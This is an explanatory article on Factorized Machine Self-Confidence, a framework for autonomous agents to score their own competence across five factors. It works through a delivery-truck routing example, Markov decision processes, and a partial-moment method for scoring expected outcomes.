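# Factorized machine self-confidence: the five factors an autonomous agent can use to assess its own competence

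## What does an agent need before it can judge its own competence?

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous agent's own estimate of its ability to achieve assigned goals, given uncertainty about the world, its state and its reasoning. The idea comes from robotics and research on how people work with autonomous machines. Since 2016, researchers, most of them at the University of Colorado Boulder, have developed a way to compute it called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which splits the estimate into five separately scored factors.

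A typical user of an agent's estimate of its own competence is a dispatch supervisor who must approve or cancel an autonomous delivery truck's run before it starts. The supervisor doesn't know the truck's software in detail and can't inspect it. If the driver were human, the supervisor could judge the next trip fairly well from a few observed ones. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that this inference fails for autonomous systems, because they succeed and fail in ways that people do not. A truck that copes well with one road network may do badly on another that looks no harder to a person. Supervisors of aircraft that fly beyond visual range, the subject of *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, have even less information, since they see only sensor readings and telemetry.

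The fullest definition of machine self-confidence appears in an earlier paper by members of the same group, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018). It defines self-confidence as an agent's "perceived ability" to achieve its goals within a defined region of autonomous behaviour. Because this ability is only perceived, an agent may report high self-confidence and still be bad at the task. The definition also covers more than the probability of success. Suppose a truck has a 95% chance of arriving on time, but nearly always with only seconds to spare. A small error in its traffic model would turn most of those successes into failures, so an engineer who knew this would have little confidence in the design.

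Self-confidence also differs from an explanation of individual decisions. Much research on explainable AI tries to show why an agent took a particular action, such as why the truck turned left at the third junction. Most of these methods assume that the agent can do the job, whereas self-assessment is meant to determine whether it can. The two sometimes overlap. One explanatory method identifies an agent's "critical states", the situations in which a poor choice has the worst consequences, and a supervisor could read these as a list of likely trouble spots. But the list is only as reliable as the agent's reward function, and it omits any situation that the agent's plan does not cover.

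### The delivery-truck problem

The 2024 paper works through one example in full. An autonomous truck delivers doughnuts across a road network, while a motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the cargo if it intercepts the truck. The truck cannot see the gang directly, so its software estimates the gang's location from readings by unattended ground sensors along the roads. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is.

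The difficulty is a tradeoff between time and information. Some routes include a detour that lets the sensors locate the gang first but makes the delivery late. Others reach the goal quickly but leave the gang's position uncertain, raising the chance of interception.

Israelsen and colleagues express the user's preferences as rewards, numbers that the agent collects as it goes:

- −100 for each step at which the truck is neither at the goal nor in the gang's hands
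- −1000 if the gang catches the truck
- +1000 if the truck reaches the goal without capture

A truck that spends six steps on the road and then arrives earns 1000 − 600 = 400. If the gang catches it after three steps, the total is −300 − 1000 = −1300. The values are arbitrary, as the researchers point out, but they affect the agent's behaviour. Ten steps of hiding reduce the total by as much as a capture, so an agent that maximises this reward will often risk a dash for the goal where a cautious driver would wait.

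The 2018 paper frames the same problem as a VIP escort, in which an unmanned ground vehicle leads a small convoy out of a road network while a hostile pursuer hunts for it. Its example rewards are the same except for the reward per step, which is −1 instead of −100. Under those rewards, a convoy could hide for a thousand steps before the step penalties added up to the penalty for capture. The numerical experiments in both papers instead use 2000 for success, −2000 for capture and −100 or −200 per step.

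### A model in which to rehearse the task

An agent that has to estimate its chances before setting off needs something to try the task out in. In this work it is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model with four parts:

- **States.** In the truck problem a state is the joint position of the truck and the gang.
- **Actions.** These are the five moves open to the truck.
- **Transition probabilities.** For each state and action, they give the chance of every possible next state. In the experiments the truck may go where it meant to with probability 0.7, say, and end up at a different neighbouring junction the rest of the time.
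- **Rewards.** These are the numbers set out above.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The truck problem is an MDP only if the sensors reveal the gang's position at every step. If the sensors are patchy or unreliable, the agent has to plan using a probability estimate of where the gang is, and the model becomes a partially observable MDP, which is harder to solve. Both papers describe the partially observable problem but use an ordinary MDP for their computations.

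The cumulative reward of a run is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. For planning, the usual practice is to count later rewards for less:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, a common setting in the truck experiments, the six-step delivery that earned 400 comes to about 205. The value of a state is the average of $U$ over all possible runs from that state.

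A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest value. A solver is an algorithm that computes a policy from an MDP. One well-known solver, value iteration, is guaranteed to find the optimal policy, but it must repeatedly work through every combination of state and action until its estimates settle. This is feasible for the truck, because a network of 45 junctions gives only 45 × 45 = 2,025 joint positions. A second gang would raise the count to 91,125, and each further vehicle would multiply it by 45.

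Larger problems therefore need an approximate solver, and the truck experiments use Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the truck's current state, tries an action in the model, samples the next state from the transition probabilities, and repeats this for a fixed number of moves. It then adds up the rewards and uses the total to revise its estimates for the states and actions along that path. After many such simulations, it picks the action with the best estimate. One parameter sets the number of simulations, and another sets how readily the search tries actions that have not looked promising so far.

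The search depth is the number of moves that each imagined run looks ahead. If the goal is six moves away and the depth is three, no imagined run reaches the +1000 reward, so the search accounts only for the driving penalty and the risk of capture. A greater depth lets the search reach more distant rewards but also gives it more to explore. Five actions make 125 possible sequences over three moves and almost two million over nine, while the truck experiments allow only 100 or 1,000 repetitions for each decision. With suitable settings and enough computing time, the search can get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, but a truck with a gang somewhere behind it has limited time to decide.

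Once the solver has produced a policy, the agent can use Monte Carlo simulation to see how good it is. Like the search, the simulation draws random samples, but it only runs the finished policy many times in the model and records the cumulative reward each time, usually without the discount. For one illustration, Israelsen and colleagues ran the policy 10,000 times with the same map and starting positions. The resulting distribution shows how often the truck gets through and how badly the failures turn out. The two factors for which the researchers have given formulas and tests both start from distributions like this one.

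### Why the agent's own model is not enough

This rehearsal takes place inside a model that somebody wrote, and the model leaves things out. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, coined the term "bounded rationality" for reasoning with limited computing power, information and means of acting. Every real agent has these limits, and so does every engineer who designs one. The designers have to choose which features of the world the software will represent.

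The truck's designers therefore considered some of the influences on its performance. They knew how a truck moves along a road network, that the gang existed, and had some idea of how it usually behaves. They did not account for other influences. Unusual weather may degrade the sensors. The onboard computer may lack the power to find a safe route through a very large network. A customer may later add a demand that the software cannot weigh, such as saving fuel or keeping strictly to the speed limit. Changing the cargo from doughnuts to bread, however, does not affect the difficulty of the task.

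If the design assumptions hold during the task, the agent will probably perform about as well as its designers intended. If one fails, the odds of success usually fall, sometimes sharply. Failure still isn't certain, because something else might offset the problem, such as the gang's motorcycles breaking down.

One response is to list the assumptions and have the agent check each of them while it works. Other research groups have built robots that do this, an approach known as assumption-alignment tracking. Israelsen and colleagues regard their own approach, FaMSeC, as complementary, and give two reasons for not relying on a list. The checks for a sophisticated agent could require more computation than the task itself, and no designer can name in advance every assumption that will matter. FaMSeC instead examines the assumptions' combined effect by comparing what the agent achieves, or expects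 to achieve, with what somebody wants from it. This takes much less bookkeeping, but the agent can still detect only what its designers built it to look for, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation of their method.

### Somebody has to set the standard

A distribution of rewards does not by itself show whether an agent is competent. The framework also needs an evaluator to judge the agent and a competency standard, which is the level of performance or behaviour the evaluator scores it against. The evaluator might be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, a systems engineer, a city official or a piece of software, including the agent itself. But the standard comes from a source outside the agent, which may be a user, a company policy, an engineering specification or a professional body.

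The truck could be judged by either of two standards. The first is a minimum cumulative reward of zero. Under the rewards above, the truck meets this standard if it reaches the goal in at most ten steps without capture, since ten steps at −100 each cancel the +1000 at the end. The second is a minimum rate of safe deliveries, such as nine out of ten, however long they take. A cautious truck that always arrives safely in twelve steps earns −200 on every run, so the same behavior always fails the first standard and fully meets the second.

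The verdict also depends on the context, which is everything outside the software that bears on the task, including the road network, the choice of sensors, the starting positions, the traffic, and the temperature of the onboard processor. The agent is only the algorithms, models and data, which an operator could install on a fleet of identical vehicles or adapt for an aerial drone. A claim that the software is competent is therefore of little use unless it includes the conditions. A useful claim would be that with this configuration, on this network, the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with a 200 kg load at no more than 50 km/h, while the sensors operate between 0 and 30 °C.

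Relying on an outside standard means the evaluator has to know enough about the task to choose a sensible one. Israelsen and colleagues concede that ensuring this without bias could be a major undertaking in some settings.

Their framework also separates what an agent achieves from how it achieves it. Whether the truck reaches the goal within a set time and without capture is a question about what it achieves. Whether the solver searched far enough ahead, and whether the policy steers away from the gang when the model indicates that it is near, are questions about how. A truck with a poor planner may get through because the gang happened to ride the other way, while a truck with an optimal policy may still fail on most runs because every road to the goal passes the gang. A supervisor who sees only the record of deliveries cannot tell these cases apart, though the first calls for a better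 planner and the second for a different route or a cancelled run.

The distinction between what an agent achieves and how it achieves it differs slightly from ordinary usage. If the evaluator wants the truck to stay at least four junctions away from the gang, Israelsen and colleagues count that as part of what the agent achieves, even though it describes a manner of driving. They use "how" mainly for the machinery that produces the behaviour, such as the model and the solver.

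### Before, during or after the run

An agent could assess itself before, during or after a task. The dispatcher may want an estimate before the truck leaves, a new one on the road when a street closure is reported, or one after the run to help decide whether the software needs an upgrade. Most of the published work on FaMSeC covers assessment before the task. The 2018 and 2024 papers both develop their formulas for this case, and *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes an online experiment in which operators of a simple navigation task received a report of this kind.

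Assessing competence before departure fits the supervisor's decision, which has to be made by then, but the estimate can become outdated. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that an assessment made beforehand predicts poorly in a changing environment, because the task, the surroundings or the behaviour of other agents may change during the run. It proposes comparing the agent's predictions with its observations during the run and repeating the assessment when the two diverge. Before departure, the agent has no observations from the run to compare. It has its model and perhaps a record of earlier trips, and if the model puts the gang on the wrong side of town, every simulated run will repeat the mistake.

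## What are the five factors, and where did they come from?

Simulated runs can mislead a supervisor for several reasons. For example, the model may be wrong, the planner may look too few moves ahead, or the software may misread the dispatcher's request. A supervisor who sees only one overall score cannot tell which of these has happened, so FaMSeC scores five factors separately: interpretation of the user's command, model validity, solver quality, expected outcome and past performance. Aitken and colleagues proposed this list in *Assurances and machine self-confidence for enhanced trust in autonomous systems* (2016), after other researchers had tried different ways to represent self-confidence.

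### Before the five factors

Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues described machine self-confidence in *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* (2015). In their method, human experts evaluate a system's individual capabilities and record where and when each is likely to fail in a particular kind of task. For the delivery truck, an engineer might give a low rating to any run that crosses a part of the network with few ground sensors. When such a task comes up, the supervisor sees the engineer's rating.

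The drawback is that experts have to assign a value in advance for every scenario the machine could meet, as *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) points out. On a network of 45 junctions, there are 85,140 ways to place the truck, the gang and the goal at different junctions, without counting weather or sensor faults. Experts could rate groups of similar arrangements instead, but they would have to judge which arrangements are similar for the truck, and people are not good at this.

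In the same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject. Its contents list, *No. 5: Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, includes work on military systems, adaptive flight control, language understanding and robots that pick parts out of bins. Some of these methods suited only one kind of machine. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) describes how Kaipa and colleagues used statistical tests to estimate whether a robot's sensors could find a part matching the one it needed. This method has no obvious equivalent for a truck choosing a route.

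Kuter and Miller's symposium paper, *Computational Mechanisms to Support Reporting of Self Confidence of Automated/Autonomous Systems*, describes software that evaluates its own plan. They worked with hierarchical planners, which break a task into smaller ones until the machine can do each one directly. The software searches for contingencies that would make the plan fail, a technique known as counter-planning, and then tries to repair the plan so that it works around each one. A plan that can survive these contingencies is stable and deserves more confidence.

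Suppose the truck's plan crosses a bridge and then takes the only road to the goal. The planner can repair the plan when the bridge closes if the network has a second one, but no repair will help if the gang blocks the road to the goal.

In their 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues objected that this method relies heavily on fixed knowledge bases and ontologies, which are formal catalogues of the things in a domain and how they relate. It therefore supports assessments only where the environment, task and system are already well understood. For example, the search for threats will not find flooded roads if nobody has entered them in the catalogue.

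Kuter and Miller then co-wrote *Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Sweet, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016) with Ahmed, one of the Boulder researchers. The paper reviews the earlier approaches, and Israelsen and colleagues trace their definition of self-confidence to it, among other works. A rating of how well a plan withstands known threats covers only some of the uncertainty in that definition. For example, the planner's model of the world may be wrong, or the planner itself may be poor.

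Aitken and colleagues divided self-confidence into the five factors and computed each one from information that the agent already has once it has set up and solved its task, such as the distribution of rewards from the truck's simulated runs. Israelsen and colleagues later called this information "problem-solving statistics". Experts still have to decide which statistics matter and how to read them, but they do this when they design the agent and no longer have to rate each scenario by hand.

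The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, is a precedent for this. It estimates both where the object is and how large its own error is likely to be. Engineers can check the error estimate against simulations and real sensor data, and the two agree if the filter is correctly tuned. Israelsen and Ahmed use the filter as their model for an agent that can be trusted about its own limits. But a Kalman filter has to report only one kind of error, while a truck's chances of success depend on several parts of its software at once, which makes its self-assessment much harder to check.

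The "assurances" in the title of Aitken and colleagues' paper are properties or behaviours of a machine that can raise or lower a user's trust. Israelsen and Ahmed stress that designers should aim for appropriate use, and that more trust is not always better. A report of low self-confidence from the truck is useful if it leads the dispatcher to cancel a run that would have failed. Separate factors can also help the dispatcher decide what to do next. A low score for interpretation is a reason to rephrase the command, while a low score for the solver might be a reason to give the planner more computing time.

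### From the command to the road

The Boulder researchers explain the factors with a block diagram of a typical decision-making agent. Each box is a part of the agent's software, and each factor is a score calculated from one or more of these parts. A single delivery can illustrate the whole diagram.

Suppose the dispatcher types, "Get the doughnuts to the stadium by noon and stay clear of the gang." The software must first turn this sentence into a formal task, including the rewards the truck will try to maximise. The 2018 diagram calls this step the "Interpreter", and the 2024 diagram "Parse Intentions". The interpretation factor scores how well the agent understood the user's intentions and translated them into a suitable task. If the software attaches only a small penalty to capture, the truck may rush to the stadium by a road the dispatcher would not have chosen. One possible competency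 standard is that the agent should rank a set of routes in the same order as the user would.

The agent also needs a model of the task, its surroundings and its own state. The model validity factor assesses whether this model, which may be assumed or learned, represents the real world well enough. The agent has to compare the measurements and events it predicted with those it observes, and check whether they agree closely enough to meet a threshold. If the model gives the truck a 70% chance of reaching the junction it was aiming for, but the truck gets there half the time, the score should fall.

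The solver then works out a policy from the model. Solver quality concerns whether the solver's approximations suit this task and model. Israelsen and colleagues compare its standard to the tolerance an engineer sets for a numerical calculation, the minimum quality the answer must reach before anyone uses it.

Model validity and solver quality are harder to separate in learning agents, because both the model and the policy may come from training data. The researchers use model validity to assess whether the model itself is sufficient. Solver quality takes the model as given and covers only whether the data are sufficient for the solver to find a good policy.

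Once the agent has a policy, it can predict the results of following it. The expected outcome factor scores whether the range of possible results is favourable. It compares them with acceptable ranges for whatever the evaluator cares about, which may include more than reward. A truck with an optimal policy but no route that avoids the gang would score low on this factor.

Israelsen and colleagues explain the difference between solver quality and expected outcome by comparing them to an athlete's ability and the athlete's prediction of how a game will end. A very good player whose team is far behind late in the game may rightly expect to lose. A weak, naive player may expect to win, but that prediction is unreliable. Likewise, a low solver quality score is a reason to doubt the expected outcome score.

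Finally the truck drives off, and the agent records its actions, its observations and how the run ends. The user may also give feedback. The past performance factor concerns what this history, or other available information about similar tasks, implies about the next attempt. Agents that do similar work could share their experience. The factor also applies to agents that don't learn. For example, a truck whose planning software never changes could still keep a list of the networks on which the gang caught it. For this factor, the standard defines how much different kinds of past experience should count.

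The expected outcome factor covers what the agent achieves, and the other four mainly cover how it achieves it. The division is not strict, because a study of solver quality might also show the best result any solver could reach on a given network.

### Old names and new ones

The names and symbols of the factors changed between the 2018 and 2024 papers.

| Factor | Name and symbol in 2018 | Name and symbol in 2024 | Part of the agent that it scores |
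|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Interpretation of user intent and task, $x_I$ | Alignment with user intent, $I_A$ | The component that turns the command into a formal task |
| Model validity | Model and data validity, $x_M$ | Model and data validity, $I_M$ | The model of the task, the environment and the agent's state |
| Solver quality | Solver quality, $x_Q$ | Solver quality, $I_S$ | The solver and the policy it produces |
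| Expected outcome | Expected outcome assessment, $x_O$ | Expected outcome assessment, $I_O$ | The predicted results of following the policy |
| Past performance | Past history and experiences, $x_P$ | Historical performance and experience, $I_H$ | The record of earlier tasks |

The letter $I$ stands for "indicator", the 2024 paper's term for a function that compares outcomes and states with a competency standard. Every indicator depends on the agent, the context and the standard.

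Most of the changes are only in wording, but the interpretation factor also became broader. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues described it mainly in terms of rewards. With a natural-language interface, for example, it would measure how well the software mapped the user's words to reward functions. It was highest when the rewards perfectly expressed the supervisor's preferences.

The factor's defining question stayed almost the same in 2024, but Israelsen and colleagues now require more for a perfect score. The entire Markov decision process, including the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, has to describe the task the supervisor wants done. Someone could then use the model as an exact specification of the task.

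Suppose the dispatcher wants the truck to collect a parcel on the way and take it to the goal. The states in the truck's model contain only the positions of the truck and the gang, so the truck gets the same reward for reaching the goal with or without the parcel. Changing the size of that reward won't help, because the problem is the choice of states. Under the broader reading, the agent should get a low interpretation score even if its rewards look sensible.

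The broader reading also means that the transition probabilities matter to two factors. Model validity depends on whether they match what really happens, and interpretation depends on whether they describe the task the supervisor had in mind. If the dispatcher means a night delivery and the software loads a model of daytime traffic, the model describes the wrong task, even if it is accurate for daytime. Its predictions will start to fail once the truck is on the road, and model validity should then drop too, so one mistake would lower both scores.

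### How the scores should respond

Both papers include a table showing how the factors should change when something about the task or the agent changes. The 2018 version uses an illustrative scale from −1 (no confidence) to +1 (complete confidence). The 2024 version gives only the direction of each change.

| Scenario | Expected behaviour in 2024 | Expected behaviour in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The truck attempts the task for the first time, and its task description matches the supervisor's preferences | Interpretation higher, past performance lower | Interpretation = 1, past performance = 0 |
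| The rewards are uncertain, and the truck did badly on this network before | Interpretation lower, past performance lower | Interpretation = 0, past performance below 0 |
| The model divides time and space more finely | Model validity higher | Model validity approaches 1 |
| The solver runs more simulations | Solver quality higher | Solver quality approaches 1 |
| The truck must go somewhere else before the goal | Expected outcome lower as the stop gets further from the goal or the time limit gets shorter | Expected outcome lower as the stop gets further from the exit |

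These entries are expected behaviours, not measurements. The researchers reasoned through hypothetical cases to decide how a sensible score would behave, and a formula for any of the factors would have to behave the same way. For the 2024 cases, they assume that the desired outcome is to reach the goal within a set time without being captured, and that the agent keeps a record of earlier runs but does not use it to update its model.

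The two versions score past performance differently. In 2018, a truck with no history scores 0, the middle of the scale, while a truck with a bad history scores below 0. In the 2024 table, both are rated "lower", although the text explains that there is no evidence yet about whether a truck on its first run is better or worse than its model predicts. A dispatcher would want to know which case applies, because a new truck may deserve a trial run, while one that the gang has caught several times on the same roads probably does not.

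In the scenario with a bad history, the interpretation score falls because the supervisor changes the instructions after the earlier failures, for example by asking the truck to be more careful. The software may make mistakes when it translates the new instructions into rewards, so the agent is less sure that it has the right task, regardless of its record.

A finer model should get a higher model validity score because it can represent the truck's movements more precisely, but only if the added detail is correct. A model that tracks the gang every ten metres is no better than a coarse one if its assumptions about the gang's behaviour are wrong.

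Added detail also makes the problem harder to solve. If the designers double the number of positions on the 45-junction network to 90, the truck and gang have 8,100 possible joint positions instead of 2,025. The goal may also be twice as many moves away, so a search of the same depth covers only half the distance. Unless the agent gets more computing power or time, solver quality may fall while model validity rises.

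More simulations should improve the policy, which also affects the expected outcome because the agent predicts its results by simulating that policy. Although the five scores are separate, a change in one part of the agent will often change several of them.

Adding a stop or shortening the time limit makes success harder without changing the agent. Suppose 80% of the simulated runs reach the goal safely within ten steps, but only 50% do so within six. If the dispatcher cuts the limit to six steps, the expected outcome score should fall. In the scenarios with a finer model or more simulations, by contrast, the limits of the agent's own software determine how well it can do. The 2024 paper calls all five cases shifts in "context", but by its own definitions the model and the solver belong to the agent.

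### Which factors an agent can compute today

The Boulder researchers have published formulas and numerical tests for two of the five factors, expected outcome and solver quality. In 2016, Aitken and colleagues gave a method for expected outcome that compares how far the predicted rewards lie above a minimum acceptable value with how far they lie below it. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues added a method for solver quality that compares the agent's solver with a trusted reference solver. The 2024 paper develops both in more detail. A later article, *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, defines a more general version of the expected outcome factor, called generalized outcome assessment.

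The 2024 paper discusses the difficulties of calculating interpretation, model validity and past performance and suggests ideas for future work, but it does not provide a working calculation for any of them. Israelsen and colleagues describe interpretation and past performance as especially hard to formulate. Israelsen and Ahmed's 2022 summary had already listed computable measures for all three as future work.

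The two existing methods also depend on the factors that still lack a method. To calculate the expected outcome, Aitken and colleagues assumed that the other four factors were perfect: the agent had understood the command, its model was right, its policy was optimal and it had encountered the task before. The 2018 method for solver quality drops only the assumption of an optimal policy. Starting this way was reasonable because it let the researchers study one factor at a time, but it limits what a dispatcher can learn from the scores. If the truck's model is wrong, the expected outcome score can still be +1, and the dispatcher does not yet have a tested model validity score to check.

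## How does an agent score the outcomes it expects?

The expected outcome factor, $I_O$, is a score between −1 and +1 that compares an agent's predicted results with the competency standard. Israelsen and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how to calculate it, building on the method of Aitken and colleagues (2016).

### From simulated runs to a score

The calculation has six steps:

1. The agent simulates its policy many times in its own model.
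2. It records the undiscounted total reward, $z$, of each run. Together the totals give an estimated distribution, $\hat f(z)$.
3. The evaluator chooses $z^*$, the lowest total that is acceptable.
4. The agent calculates two averages over all the runs. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed $z^*$, with runs below $z^*$ counting as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, with runs above $z^*$ counting as zero.
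5. It divides the UPM by the LPM. A ratio above 1 means that the average excess is larger than the average shortfall.
6. It converts the ratio, which can be anything from zero to infinity, into a score between −1 and +1.

In symbols:

$$\text{UPM} = \int_{z^*}^{\infty} (z - z^*)\,\hat f(z)\,dz \qquad\qquad \text{LPM} = \int_{-\infty}^{z^*} (z^* - z)\,\hat f(z)\,dz$$

$$I_O = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-k \ln(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}} - 1 = \frac{\text{UPM}^k - \text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k + \text{LPM}^k}$$

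Suppose a task has two equally likely results, +25 and −5, and the evaluator sets $z^*$ at 0. The UPM is half of 25, or 12.5, and the LPM is half of 5, or 2.5, so their ratio is 5. With $k$ = 1, the score is (12.5 − 2.5) / (12.5 + 2.5) = 2/3, so the agent is fairly confident but not certain of doing well enough.

The constant $k$ sets how sharply the score changes when the ratio is near 1. With $k$ = 2, the same two results would score 0.92. Scores from two systems are comparable only if both use the same $k$. All the examples below use $k$ = 1.

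Israelsen and colleagues also give a more general formula that raises each margin above or below $z^*$ to a power, $\alpha$, before averaging. With $\alpha$ = 0, the size of a margin makes no difference, and the ratio is the probability of beating $z^*$ divided by the probability of missing it. With $\alpha$ = 2, large margins count for much more because they are squared. They chose $\alpha$ = 1, the first-order version, because a dispatcher can understand an average excess and an average shortfall without much training in statistics.

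Computing time grows with the number of simulated runs and the length of the longest run. Too few runs can make the score misleading. If no simulated run falls below $z^*$, the LPM is zero, the ratio is infinite and the score is exactly +1. If the gang catches the truck on average once in every thousand trips, a batch of 1,000 simulated runs has about a 37% chance of containing no capture, and the agent would then report complete confidence. To save computing time, the agent can reuse earlier simulations and add to them when it reassesses itself, an approach that Israelsen and colleagues mention and that McGinley explored in a 2022 master's thesis at Boulder.

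### The truck on three road networks

For the delivery truck, Israelsen and colleagues set $z^*$ at 0, the break-even standard that the truck meets by arriving safely within ten steps.

In 10,000 simulated runs of an optimal policy on one network, the total rewards formed two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than it got through, and the score was below zero. A better planner could not have helped, because value iteration had already found the best policy for that network. The network and the starting positions made the task too hard to meet the standard.

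The researchers then compared three networks, with 1,000 simulated runs on each:

- On the hardest network, the truck cannot reach the goal without being captured. The score is −1.
- On the next, the truck has a better chance of escaping, but only a few paths lead to the goal and success depends on the gang moving the right way. The score is still negative.
- The easiest network has several escape routes and several paths to the goal, and the score is positive.

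The reward function was the same in all three cases and the policy was always optimal, so the differences in score came from the networks. Israelsen and colleagues therefore described this factor in 2018 as related to the task's intrinsic difficulty. With an approximate planner, a low score could also come from a poor policy.

A truck can score 0 even when it is much more likely to get through than not. If every delivery earns 400 and every capture loses 1,300, as in the two runs worked out earlier, the average excess matches the average shortfall when the truck delivers safely on about 76% of its runs. A truck that succeeds 70% of the time would score −0.16, which a dispatcher might wrongly take to mean that it will probably fail.

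### Why the agent's own value function is not enough

An agent that plans with a Markov decision process already has a value function that estimates how well it will do from each state. Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons to use partial moments rather than just set a minimum for the estimated value.

Setting a separate minimum for every state would take a lot of work. The evaluator would need 2,025 of them on the 45-junction network, most for positions the truck is unlikely to reach. Setting one for each of the five actions in each state would raise the total to 10,125.

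An average also hides how much results vary. A truck that always arrives in eight steps earns 200 on every run. Another truck arrives in six steps on 88% of its runs and loses its cargo after three steps on the rest, and it also averages about 200. Ignoring the discount, the value function would rate the two trucks almost the same, although the second loses roughly one load in eight.

The numbers in a reward function also have no fixed meaning. If an engineer multiplied every reward by ten, the truck would behave the same way, but its value function would be ten times as large. In practice, engineers adjust the rewards until the agent behaves as they want, so it is hard to say what value would be good enough.

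Factorized machine self-confidence scores expected outcomes with a separate function called a meta-utility. The agent's built-in utility is its value function, which helps it choose actions. The meta-utility scores the results of those actions against what the evaluator wants, but plays no part in choosing the actions. An evaluator can set or change it after the agent has its policy. It also doesn't have to be easy to optimise, so it can use partial-moment ratios, which are awkward to maximise directly but simple to calculate from finished runs.

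In FaMSeC, the agent uses the meta-utility only to report on itself. Israelsen and colleagues mention one early attempt to go further, in which Mellinkoff, Ahmed and Burns (2020) used the expected outcome score to direct the training of simulated lunar rovers on uncertain terrain. The analysis helped identify which model parameters and operating conditions improved or worsened the rovers' expected performance. The 2024 paper calls these results promising but notes that a real rover would need a very accurate terrain model and could not risk sliding into a crater while learning.

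A meta-utility should also match the way people judge risk, since a person will read the score. Israelsen and colleagues start from cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also give too much weight to the chance of extreme results and too little to the chance of average ones.

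Prospect theory describes these tendencies with curves that are hard to estimate for an individual dispatcher. The researchers replaced them with partial moments, which financial analysts already used to rate investments. Partial moments can be calculated without assuming a shape for the distribution, and their most general form includes the utilities of prospect theory as special cases.

The first-order version, however, keeps only the reference point. A gain of 100 cancels a loss of 100, and probabilities are not reweighted. A dispatcher who feels losses more strongly than gains would be unhappy with many trucks that score 0, even though the researchers describe that score as neutral.

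### What the score can and cannot distinguish

The UPM minus the LPM always equals the average total minus $z^*$. With $k$ = 1, this gives a simpler way to write the score:

$$I_O = \frac{\text{average of } z - z^*}{\text{average distance of } z \text{ from } z^*}$$

The score is positive when the average result is above $z^*$ and negative when it is below. The spread of results changes only the size of the score. Israelsen and colleagues objected that the value function reduces all the possible results to an average, but the sign of their own score also depends only on an average, which somewhat weakens their objection.

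The size of the score can be ambiguous too, as the researchers acknowledge. Results of +5 and −5 at even odds score 0, and so do results of +50 and −50. A good score can also come from very different kinds of risk. Consider two hypothetical policies, both with $z^*$ = 0:

- A steady policy earns 100 on 95% of its runs and loses 380 on the other 5%.
- A long-shot policy loses 20 on 95% of its runs and earns 1,900 on the other 5%.

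Both have a UPM of 95 and an LPM of 19, so both score 2/3. The score therefore doesn't distinguish them, though most dispatchers would want to know which one they were approving.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest two remedies, a higher value of $\alpha$ or separate thresholds for gains and losses. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 distinguishes the steady policy from the long shot, with ratios of about 1.3 and 475. But it can't distinguish ±5 from ±50, because multiplying every margin by ten multiplies the ratio's numerator and denominator by the same factor. Separate thresholds can distinguish them. If the evaluator counts any gain above 0 but only losses worse than −20, results of ±5 include no unacceptable loss and score +1, while results of ±50 score 0.25.

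The score also loses information when every result falls on the same side of $z^*$. A truck that always arrives in nine steps earns 100 on each run and one that always arrives in one step earns 900, but both score +1. The researchers interpret +1 as certainty that the agent will vastly exceed the standard, but their synthetic examples give +1 whenever every result is above $z^*$, however small the margin. This is an important weakness because machine self-confidence is supposed to be lower for an agent that only just succeeds.

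One remedy is to calculate the score for a range of standards. Israelsen and colleagues call the resulting set of scores a confidence profile. If the evaluator raises the standard $z^*$ from 0 to 200, the nine-step truck's score drops from +1 to −1, while the one-step truck's score stays at +1.

### When a better policy gets a lower score

The researchers add that a meta-utility should ideally be congruent, meaning that it scores one policy higher than another exactly when the agent's own value function does. Without congruence, an agent could improve its policy and report less confidence as a result.

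The partial-moment ratio does not always meet this condition. The following figures are not from the 2024 paper, but they follow from its formulas with $z^*$ = 0:

| Possible results, at even odds | Average | UPM/LPM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −1 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.82 |
| +100 or −50 | 25 | 2 | 0.33 |

An agent that maximises its average reward would choose the policy with results of +100 or −50. Switching to it from the other policy would lower the agent's score from 0.82 to 0.33.

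The same thing can happen to the truck. Suppose a long road always gets it to the goal in nine steps, for a total of 100. A short road takes two steps and earns 800 on 90% of runs, but on the other 10% the gang catches the truck after one step, for a total of −1,100. The short road averages 610, so the agent will take it. It scores 0.73, while the long road would have scored +1.

In this case, many dispatchers would agree with the score and prefer the long road, which points to a conflict between the researchers' aims. They wanted a separate meta-utility partly to account for spread and rare disasters, but it could not do so when comparing policies if it always ranked them in the same order as the value function. An evaluator has to decide whether the score should follow the agent's preferences or correct them.

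A weaker version of the condition does hold. If one policy is at least as likely as another to exceed any given total, its score can't be lower. So extra training never reduces the score if it makes bad results rarer without making good ones less likely.

### Which ratio is the Omega ratio?

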